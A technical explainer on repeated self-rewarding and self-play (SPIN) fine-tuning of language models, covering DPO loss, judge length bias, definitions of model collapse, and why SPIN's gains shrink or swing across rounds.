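# Plateau, drift and collapse in repeated self-rewarding and self-play fine-tuning

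## How a model is trained in rounds on its own answers

Self-rewarding training and self-play fine-tuning are two ways to improve a language model using text it wrote itself. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by sampling from them. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of examples until it behaves like an assistant. Good examples written by people are expensive, so developers may instead have the model generate answers, build training data from them, and train a new model on that data. This cycle is called a round, and the new model is the starting point for the next one. Researchers who run several rounds often find that the later ones bring smaller gains, longer answers and less variety, and sometimes a worse model. Results vary,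 and much depends on what goes into a round.

### One prompt, two methods

Both methods start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train it to reproduce given example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, one token after another. The loss is lowest when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the examples. The human-written examples used at this stage are the seed data. Without this step, as Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, a description of Nvidia's training toolkit, point out, the base model is very unlikely to follow instructions at all, and there would be little worth comparing.

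Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. One of their example prompts asks about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton. The answer in the dataset says that the respondent has no current data but that buses have historically been the most popular. The model's own answer gives figures that are probably invented: 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. SPIN makes a preference pair by marking the dataset answer as chosen and the model's answer as rejected, without comparing them first. The developers do the same for every prompt in the set, then train the model to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. In the next round, the new model answers the prompts, and its answers become the new rejected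 ones.

Chen and colleagues took SPIN's chosen answers from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the literature is a little loose in calling them "human". The method depends on these answers coming from outside the loop and staying fixed.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, do without them. Suppose their model gets the Southampton question. It samples four answers. The same model then uses a grading prompt to score each answer out of five, which makes it an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare answers). If the scores are 4.3, 4.0, 3.3 and 2.7, the top answer becomes the chosen one, the bottom answer becomes the rejected one, and the other two go unused. If the top and bottom scores are equal, the developers discard the pair. After training, the new model both writes and grades the answers in the next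 round.

The later cases depend on this difference. In SPIN, the chosen answer is human-written in every round, so training can only push the model away from the invented percentages. In self-rewarding training, after the seed stage, the model writes both answers in the pair and also judges them. If the judge favours confident figures, the answer with the percentages wins, and the next model produces more answers like it and judges the next round. People still influence the outcome, but only through what the seed data left in the model's weights. An external reward model, a separate scoring model that does not change during the loop, would at least keep the standard of judgement constant. Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose not to use one because a judge that does not change cannot improve.

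SPIN trains the model toward a fixed set of human answers, which limits how good the model can become, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Yuan and colleagues add that SPIN needs a human answer for every prompt.

### The training step

Both methods train on their pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) or something very close to it. Before DPO, developers with preference pairs usually fitted a reward model to them and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. That copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known exact solution of this problem:

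$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big/\,Z(x).$$

The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward $r$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels, and so the reward model drops out altogether:

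$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. $\Delta(y_w)$ measures how much more probable the chosen answer is under $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference model, and $\Delta(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference is the margin. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns $\beta$ times the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is large when that number is small. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $1-\sigma(\beta\cdot\text{margin})$, so pairs that the model already separates well count for less. The logistic version of SPIN's loss, which Chen and colleagues use, has the same form, with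 the human answer as $y_w$ and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

An example with made-up numbers shows what $\beta$ and the reference model do. The reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.08. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so the margin is zero. After some steps, both answers have a probability of 0.04. The chosen answer's probability has doubled and the rejected answer's has halved, so the margin is now $\log 4 \approx 1.386$.

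| State | β × margin | σ | Loss | Weight on next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of round, any β | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Both at 0.04, β = 1 | 1.386 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 |
| Both at 0.04, β = 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.535 | 0.626 | 0.465 |
| New round, reference replaced | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

With β at 1 the push has already faded a good deal. With β at 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, it has hardly faded, and the weight would drop to 0.20 only once the odds between the two answers had shifted by a factor of about a million instead of four. A small β therefore lets the model travel much further from the reference. (It also multiplies the whole gradient, so each raw step is smaller. The steps just keep coming for longer.)

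The loss does not depend on the absolute probabilities of the two answers. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.01 would give the same margin as 0.04 and 0.04, even though at 0.01 the chosen answer would be less likely than it was at the start.

The last row of the table is the one that matters for repeated training. In SPIN, as Shen and colleagues describe it, the reference model stays frozen within a round and is replaced by the newly trained model at the end. This resets all the ratios to one and returns the push to full strength. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a model near its reference: the reward is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and staying close preserves variety. When the reference changes every round, the loss holds the model near its starting point for that round, but nothing in the loss holds the model after the third round near the one before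 the first.

### How researchers measure the result

A question about commuting in Southampton has no answer key, so researchers mostly rely on an LLM judge again. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed baseline's answer. AlpacaEval 2.0, the most common test of this kind, has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The judge gives a probability of preferring the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with the baseline. Papers also report head-to-head comparisons between two rounds of the same model, which are a different quantity. Yuan and colleagues show GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and count a tie if its two verdicts differ, so wins and losses need not add up to 100%.

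Judges like long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, show how much by prompting a single model, the baseline itself, to be concise or detailed: its win rate ran from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms,

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\big(\Delta\text{len}/\text{std}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

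where $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline, $\Delta\text{len}$ the difference in answer length and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. The same prompting trick then moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the ranking of models agreed better with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote (a correlation of 0.98 against 0.94). It is a correction and not a cure. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the length instructions still shifted one model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29%. And the regression does nothing about other habits that judges reward, such as lists.

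Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that the model gets right, for example on GSM8K (school mathematics) or TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). It does not depend on a judge's preferences, but it can fail to measure what the training changed. Yuan and colleagues note that in several of these tests the model does not write an answer, and the researchers instead take the multiple-choice option to which it gives the highest probability.

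Diversity is how much a model's sampled answers to one prompt differ from one another. One usual measure is distinct n-grams, the number of different word sequences of length *n* divided by the total number. "Take the bus" and "take the train" contain six words, four of them different, so they score 0.67 when *n* is 1. This measure takes little compute, but it compares only wording, and longer texts score lower because common words recur. Another measure, embedding distance, compares meaning. A network turns each answer into a vector, and the measure is the average distance between the vectors, often one minus their cosine similarity. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses cosine similarity to compare only the chosen and rejected answers of a pair.

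The third measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct, so it needs questions whose answers a program can check. From *n* samples of which *c* are correct, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates it for each question as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and averages over questions. With 2 correct out of 10, pass@5 comes to 0.78. The obvious shortcut, $1-(1-0.2)^5$, gives 0.67, and such estimates are too low on average. The formula assumes independent samples, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

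A hypothetical case in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) shows how pass@k can reflect variety. One model solves three problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another solves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single try, the first model averages 53% and the second 13%. With twenty tries, the first reaches about 67% and the second about 84%, because the first almost never solves the hardest problem. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats pass@k with *k* above 1 as a sign of diversity, and also counts distinct answers. However, pass@k also depends on skill, so a model can raise it by getting better without giving more varied answers.

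### Plateau, drift, loss of diversity, collapse

Plateau, drift and loss of diversity are different things, though people tend to confuse them. A plateau means only that each round adds a smaller gain than the one before, with gains shrinking towards zero. Drift is a steady, unintended change across rounds, such as longer answers or falling scores on unrelated tests, and it can continue while the win rate rises. Loss of diversity means that the sampled answers to one prompt grow more alike. A model can lose diversity and still improve on average if the answers it stops giving were the bad ones.

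Model collapse is a progressive loss across the whole distribution of the original data, starting with rare cases, that occurs when developers train successive models on model output. A model that gives the same answer to the Southampton question every time has lost diversity on that prompt, but it may still answer correctly about rare subjects, such as obscure ferries in Hampshire.

That meaning is close to what Shumailov and colleagues, who did much to establish the term, called early model collapse. Others use the word differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error on real data, a rise without limit, vanishing variance and the appearance of invented data. Two groups even disagreed about the same curve, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. One group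 called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other denied it because the error had stopped rising. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) has since proposed another definition, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still finds no general one. Wang and colleagues use "collapse" for the DPO gradient shrinking to nothing, which stalls training and would show up as a plateau but does not imply that the model has lost any rare cases.

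### Counting the rounds

The papers do not agree on where to start counting, which makes "iteration 3" a treacherous phrase.

| Paper | After seed SFT | After 1st self-generated round | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | M1, Iteration 1 | M2, Iteration 2 | M3, Iteration 3 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | SFT | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
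| Wang and colleagues | M0, SFT Model | Iter 0 | Iter 1 | Iter 2 | Iter 3 |

Yuan and colleagues count supervised training on the seed data as their first iteration, so their three iterations include only two rounds of training on the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues number from zero, so their iteration 3 is the fourth self-play round. Wang and colleagues give the length of a standard self-rewarding run as four iterations in one sentence and five in another. M1 is the model before any training on its own answers in Yuan and colleagues' paper, but the model after one round of that training in Wang and colleagues' notation.

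## SPIN's first experiment and why its gains shrink

Chen and colleagues ran SPIN for four rounds on a single model in January 2024, and each round improved the model less than the one before. They attribute this to the model's answers approaching the human answers in its training data. Their theorems do show that training stops changing the model once the two match. But it is unclear whether the model got close to that point, because the researchers also weakened the training as the rounds went on, which could have shrunk the gains too.

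### Four rounds on one model

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a seven-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open models, had made it by fine-tuning the base model Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k, a selection of 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts at random from UltraChat200k and kept only the first exchange of each dialogue. Hugging Face had therefore already used every prompt and target answer in SPIN's training data.

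In the first round, called iteration 0, the starting model answered the 50,000 prompts, and the researchers trained it on the resulting pairs for two epochs (passes through the data). In each later round, they combined the newest 50,000 answers with the previous round's, making 100,000 pairs, and again trained for two epochs. They tested every model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with known answers.

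| Benchmark | Start | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
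| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| **Average** | **58.14** | **60.80** | **62.12** | **62.97** | **63.16** |
| Gain in average | – | 2.66 | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

The average flattens smoothly, but the scores on the six individual tests do not. TruthfulQA rose by more than 11 points in two rounds and then stopped improving. GSM8K made most of its gain in the first round and kept rising slowly. Together these two tests account for nearly four fifths of the total rise, while Winogrande and MMLU ended slightly below where they began. GSM8K accounted for almost all of the last round's gain. It rose by 0.91 points, which is 12 more correct answers out of 1,319, and no other test moved by more than 0.16 points.

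On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores written answers out of ten, the starting model got 5.94 and the next three got 6.46, 6.65 and 6.78. These gains (0.52, 0.19, 0.13) also shrink. Chen and colleagues give no MT-Bench score for iteration 3, so the only evidence that the gains nearly stopped comes from the leaderboard.

One more epoch of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat200k lowered the leaderboard average from 58.14 to 57.23. More training on the human answers alone did not help this model, so the benefit of SPIN must come from the contrast between those answers and the model's own. When the model was instead trained for more epochs on the iteration 0 pairs, most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, later epochs added little, and the model never matched the one from iteration 1.

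The SPIN paper takes this second result as proof that the rounds are necessary. Once the model has stopped inventing percentages about commuters in Southampton, a pair that contrasts those percentages with the dataset answer provides little further training signal, while new answers expose new faults. However, iteration 1 differs from extra epochs in having new answers, twice as many pairs and a new reference model, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

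### What the theorems prove

SPIN's loss comes from a game between two players. The first is a function $f$, chosen to give high values to human answers and low values to answers from the current model $p_{\theta_t}$. The second is the next model, chosen to produce answers with a high $f$, with a penalty of size $\lambda$ for moving away from $p_{\theta_t}$. The best choice for the second player has the same form as the DPO solution, $p \propto p_{\theta_t}\,e^{f/\lambda}$. Solving for $f$ gives $\lambda\log(p/p_{\theta_t})$ up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so one network can play both parts and a single loss will do:

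$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta,\theta_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y$ is the human answer, $y'$ is an answer sampled from the current model, and $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic loss. Chen and colleagues chose this loss over the simpler $\ell(t)=-t$, which has no lower bound and could let training push $f$ on the model's own answers towards minus infinity.

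Theorem 5.2 describes when training stops, assuming a convex, decreasing loss and a network that can reproduce the human data exactly. If the current model matches the data, it is a global minimum of the loss for every $\lambda$, and an ideal next round leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, there is some $\lambda$ for which it is not a global minimum, so the next round can lower the loss.

The first half follows from symmetry. When human and model answers come from the same distribution, any two answers are equally likely in either order. Whatever change a new model makes, a value of $d$ inside the loss is therefore as common as $-d$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(d)$ and $\ell(-d)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, the loss if the model doesn't change. For the second half, Chen and colleagues increase $\lambda$ slightly from zero and show that moving to the human distribution would lower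 the loss. The slope is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between model and data, summed over both directions. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

They conclude from this that training stops when, and only when, the model matches the data. They also take the small last gain as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. But training may never approach a point, even if it would stay there once it arrived.

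Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, a paper from Nanjing University and Alibaba, dispute that SPIN's training stays put once the model's answers resemble the human ones. They argue that the loss then becomes a constant, so any set of weights is optimal and training can drift. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) starts from a similar diagnosis and adds a signal from earlier rounds for when the current one vanishes. The *SPACE* argument is not quite right for SPIN's loss. The loss in *SPACE* is a difference of two terms, $\ell(a)-\ell(b)$, which cancels on average when the distributions match. SPIN uses $\ell(a-b)$, which does not cancel, and the symmetry argument shows that it rises with any move away from the match.

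But with $\lambda$ at 0.1, a change that shifts the odds between two answers by a factor of 2.7 raises the loss only from 0.693 to about 0.694. An increase that small would not keep a real model from drifting under the noise of training. Wang, Chen and colleagues did see SPIN's average fall after iteration 2 when they repeated the method from a Zephyr-7B model.

### How far an ideal round moves

Theorem 5.4 is more precise, and it applies to the logistic loss that the experiment used. If the network can represent the solution and training finds the global minimum, then

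$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Without regard to the network, the best $f$ is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\theta_t})$, again up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof then sets this equal to $\lambda\log(p_{\theta_{t+1}}/p_{\theta_t})$ to get the formula. Answers the model gives too rarely become more likely and answers it gives too often become less likely, with $1/\lambda$ setting the size of the correction.

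Taking logarithms and subtracting $\log p_{\text{data}}$ from both sides shows what happens over several rounds:

$$\log\frac{p_{\theta_{t+1}}}{p_{\text{data}}}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\log\frac{p_{\theta_t}}{p_{\text{data}}}+c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ keeps the probabilities summing to one and cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Each ideal round therefore multiplies the gap in log-odds between model and data by $1-1/\lambda$. The gap shrinks only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda > 1/2$.

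Suppose the Southampton question has only two possible answers. The cautious one has a probability of 0.6 in the dataset and 0.5 under the model.

| λ | Multiplier | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.575 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.692 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.983 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

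With $\lambda$ at 2, the model closes half the remaining gap to the target each round, so its gains shrink as Chen and colleagues describe. With $\lambda$ at 1, it reaches the target in one round. At 0.5, it jumps back and forth across the target indefinitely. At 0.1, the first round overshoots, raising the probability of the cautious answer to 0.98, and the second swings back so far that this probability falls below one in a hundred trillion.

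The experiment used 0.1 in its first three rounds.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns Theorem 5.4 into a convergence guarantee, under which each ideal round reduces the KL divergence from the data to the model to at most $1-1/\lambda$ of its previous value. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be at least 1, so it could cover only the last of the four rounds.

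This is all arithmetic from the theorem. The actual model did not swing between extremes, because real training stops far short of the ideal optimum. Iteration 0 made about 1,560 small updates and used one human answer and one sampled answer per prompt, whereas the theorem averages over every answer that either side might give. With so few samples, the loss does not have the theorem's minimum. Long answers almost never repeat, so each one appears only as chosen or only as rejected, and the loss can keep falling as long as training pulls the two apart. The size of a real round is limited mostly by how long and how hard the researchers train. The theorem's multiplier cannot explain why the gains shrank, since at the value they used it predicts growing swings.

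### The settings changed along the way

Chen and colleagues did not train equally hard in every iteration. In an appendix, they report lowering the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 5e-7 to 1e-7 for iterations 2 and 3, and raising β, the practical name for $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 5.0 for iteration 3. The model cards (the pages that describe published models) list the same learning rates, with 5e-7 for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter0* and 1e-7 for UCLA-AGI's *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter3*.

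The table compares these choices with the gains. The number of updates follows from the batch size of 64 and the two epochs. The fifth column is the number of updates multiplied by the peak learning rate, scaled so that iteration 0 equals 1. This is a crude measure of how far the weights could move, but it is reasonable here because the RMSProp optimiser divides out most of the differences in gradient size.

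| Model | Updates | Peak learning rate | β | Room to move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 0 | 1,560 | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.66 |
| Iteration 1 | 3,125 | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.32 |
| Iteration 2 | 3,125 | 1e-7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Iteration 3 | 3,125 | 1e-7 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.19 |

The training settings cannot explain the first drop in gains. Iteration 1 used the same learning rate and β as iteration 0 and made twice as many updates, yet it gained half as much. Its pairs provided less useful training signal. Half were carried over from iteration 0, where extra epochs on them had already added little. The new answers also contained fewer obvious faults. For instance, the iteration 0 model answered the Southampton question by naming buses, trains and ferries and left out the percentages, so iteration 1 had a much smaller error to correct.

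After that, the results are less clear. Iteration 2 had a fifth of iteration 1's room to change the model but achieved almost two thirds of its gain, which is about three times as much relative to the room available. This ratio is weak evidence, since doubling the length of training rarely doubles the benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that had little left to gain. With the learning rate left at 5e-7, iteration 2 might have gained more than 0.85 or might have damaged the model, and we can't tell which from this run.

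Iteration 3 kept the same low learning rate but raised β from 0.1 to 5.0. At the higher value, a training pair's weight in the update falls to 0.20 once the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of 1.32, whereas at 0.1 the same drop requires a factor of about a million. The final round could therefore hardly have changed the model much, whatever the quality of its data.

Chen and colleagues say they lowered the learning rate because they were approaching the end of self-play, and raised β because the model was close to convergence, where their theory recommends smaller steps for stability. These are sensible engineering decisions, but they rested on the assumption that the model was converging, and they partly caused the curve to flatten. The flat curve is therefore poor evidence of convergence.

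The last gain is also small next to the uncertainty in the scores. On UCLA-AGI, the researchers' Hugging Face account, the iteration 3 model has a leaderboard average of 63.70, compared with 63.16 in the paper. The GSM8K scores alone differ by almost five points (34.19 on Hugging Face and 38.97 in the paper). In the instructions for their code, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN)*, the researchers warn that scores vary with the version of the evaluation software but say that the trend stays the same. The Hugging Face scores do show the same trend. The iteration 2 model has an average of 63.54 there, which makes the last gain 0.16 instead of 0.19. That gain also depends on GSM8K, since the other five scores add up to slightly less after iteration 3 than before it.

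### Whether the model approached the human answers

The experiment tracked benchmark scores, which are only loosely related to the distance between the model and its data. A model could match UltraChat's style perfectly and still be poor at school mathematics. There is little direct evidence on that distance, and some of it contradicts the expected trend.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of human and model answers while they trained a model with SPIN. The margin between the two widened, as the loss requires, but both kinds of answer became less probable than they had been at the start of the round, with the probability of the human answers falling more slowly. The KL divergence from the data to the model decreases only when the average log-probability of the human answers increases. By that measure, their model moved away from the human data during the first round,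 while its answers became easier to tell apart from those of its predecessor. Chen and colleagues' model was trained in a different run and may have behaved differently, but the same drop could have occurred there because the loss depends only on the margin.

The gradients suggest something similar. When Li and colleagues ran the official SPIN code, the size of the gradient began near 10,000 and quickly collapsed to about 0.0001. They treat this as a sign of instability, but it also bears on why training stalls. If the model matched the data at the start of a round, every pair would still have a weight of 0.5, and gradients from individual batches would be noisy and clearly above zero, even though they cancelled on average. Near-zero gradients are more consistent with a model that has already separated almost every pair by a wide margin. Training can stall this way within a round no matter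 how far the model is from the human answers.

Chen and colleagues, on the other hand, remark that the later models' answers are typically more concise than those of iteration 0 and closer to the dataset answers. They support this with two worked examples and give no average length. One prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, a town in southern England, compares with that of its neighbours. The other asks whether two addresses in Bonn are the same place. Counting the words in the printed answers gives roughly the following:

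| Prompt | Start | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Dataset answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsham | 63 | 105 | 78 | 75 | 47 |
| Bonn | 16 | 69 | 62 | 51 | 45 |

The remark holds for both prompts, but only when compared with iteration 0. The first round made both answers much longer, and the next two shortened them, though they remained longer than before the first round. The shortening after iteration 0 makes sense. SPIN's chosen answers never change, so if the model's answers are longer than the dataset's, length becomes one of the features that distinguish rejected answers from chosen ones.

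The content gives mixed support. In the Bonn example, the model answered wrongly at the start and after iteration 0, but correctly from iteration 1 on. In the Horsham example, the dataset answer says the respondent lacks the data and recommends official statistics. The iteration 2 model also says it lacks recent data, but then cites a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC with growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8%. Those figures look a lot like the invented percentages for Southampton. If they are invented, the model was making up figures in the third round even though SPIN seemed to have stopped this in the first. Either the problem had returned or it had never fully gone away.

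### The ceiling

Fixed answers put a ceiling on the model, and Chen and colleagues suggest using a target that changes over time to get past it. In this experiment OpenAI's models wrote the answers, so the ceiling is how well those models answered UltraChat's prompts. Fixed answers also have an advantage over self-rewarding training, because they keep data from outside the loop in every round, which matters a great deal in the theory of model collapse.

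It is much less clear that the model had reached the ceiling when it stopped improving. After iteration 3, the researchers trained it for two more epochs with ordinary DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs, using answers rated by GPT-4. The leaderboard average rose from 63.16 to 64.05, with gains of about five points on TruthfulQA and four on Winogrande, so the network still had room to improve. This result fits a ceiling in the data, since the new pairs brought in answers and judgements from elsewhere, but it would fit equally well if the last two rounds had barely let the model change.

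Repeating iterations 2 and 3 at the original learning rate and β would distinguish between the two explanations. If the average still levelled off near 63, the case for a limit in the data would be much stronger. Training a classifier to tell the iteration 3 model's answers from UltraChat's would provide a second check. If the model is near that limit, the classifier should do little better than chance.

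## SPIN repeated on other models

Later groups ran SPIN on other models, and once more on the original one. None of their published round-by-round scores level off as smoothly as those of Chen and colleagues. One model's scores fluctuated around their starting value, and others peaked after two or three rounds and then fell. Several groups also changed the method to keep it stable, and the changes that helped give some clues about what goes wrong.

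### Swings on Llama 3.1 8B

Wang and colleagues ran SPIN for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B as a baseline for their own method. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 good answers from two public datasets, Open Assistant and UltraFeedback, and on 1,871 examples of how to grade answers. They split another 20,000 prompts into slices and used a new slice in each round. They also ran a variant, SPIN-Fair, in which the rejected answer is the lowest-scored of several that the model wrote, so that SPIN gets some of the benefit that the rival methods get from selection.

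| Model | SPIN, length-controlled win rate | SPIN, plain win rate | SPIN, length | SPIN-Fair, length-controlled | SPIN-Fair, plain | SPIN-Fair, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.73 | 5.96 | 1324 | 8.73 | 5.96 | 1324 |
| Iteration 0 | 5.63 | 5.28 | 1712 | 7.37 | 6.40 | 1555 |
| Iteration 1 | 7.09 | 4.72 | 1150 | 7.82 | 5.59 | 1239 |
| Iteration 2 | 4.97 | 4.72 | 1705 | 5.83 | 5.47 | 1736 |
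| Iteration 3 | 8.93 | 6.83 | 1404 | 9.82 | 7.20 | 1398 |

The model's length-controlled win rate was below its starting value after each of the first three rounds of SPIN and 0.2 points above it after the fourth. Over the four rounds, average answer length rose by 388 characters, fell by 562, rose by 555 and then fell by 301. These results show swings rather than a plateau or steady lengthening, and SPIN-Fair follows the same pattern.

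The swings in length are more certain than the swings in quality. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 5%, the standard error is up to about 0.8 points. Iterations 1 and 2 of SPIN have the same win rate before adjusting for length, so all of the 2.1-point fall between them comes from that adjustment. Quality probably did change somewhat, because the MT-Bench scores, which are not adjusted for length, started at 4.81 and then went to 4.68, 5.01, 4.76 and 5.11. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the model started at 6.3 and scored between 3.5 and 4.7 after every round of SPIN.

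Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's weak results to its fixed chosen answers, which limit how much a model can improve. That limit explains why a model stops improving, but it doesn't explain why the model falls below one given only supervised training on answers from the same collections.

Overshooting fits the lengths better. Once iteration 0 writes long answers, length easily distinguishes rejected answers from chosen ones, so the next round pushes towards short answers. If it pushes too far, the rejected answers become recognisably short, and the round after that pushes back towards longer ones. The ideal SPIN update overshoots in this way when β is 0.1, as it is here. The match is loose, since the theory predicts growing swings and these had shrunk by the last round, with only 125 to 156 updates per round.

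The slices could also have caused the swings, since both variants presumably used the same dataset answers in the same order. The prompts alone can't explain them, because when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own best-rated answers to the same prompts, average length rose from 1385 to 1487 without reversing. A second run with the slices in a different order would show whether the dataset answers were responsible.

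### Opponents from earlier rounds

If overshooting is the problem, including answers from older models among the rejected ones should help. The iteration 1 model's answers averaged 1150 characters and the iteration 0 model's 1712, so rejected answers drawn equally from both would average about 1430, and length would barely distinguish them from the preferred answers. Wang and colleagues describe taking rejected answers only from the current model. Chen and colleagues' code uses answers from the two latest models, although their formal algorithm uses only one.

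Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, tested different sources of rejected answers on Gemma 2B, a small model. They trained it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Drawing the rejected answers from two earlier models worked better than drawing them from one. They also tried fictitious play, an idea from game theory in which the opponent is an even mixture of all previous versions of the model, and found it promising from the third iteration on.

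Their other change pulls the model back towards the base model. They replace SPIN's reference model with a blend of the previous model and the base,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \propto \pi_{t-1}^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha},$$

which is equivalent to splitting the KL penalty between the two. Alami and colleagues report that this helped on certain tasks. It would not cure overshooting in theory, though. If $g_t$ is the gap in log-odds between model and data before a round, SPIN's ideal update becomes

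$$g_{t+1} = \left(\alpha-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)g_t + (1-\alpha)\,g_0.$$

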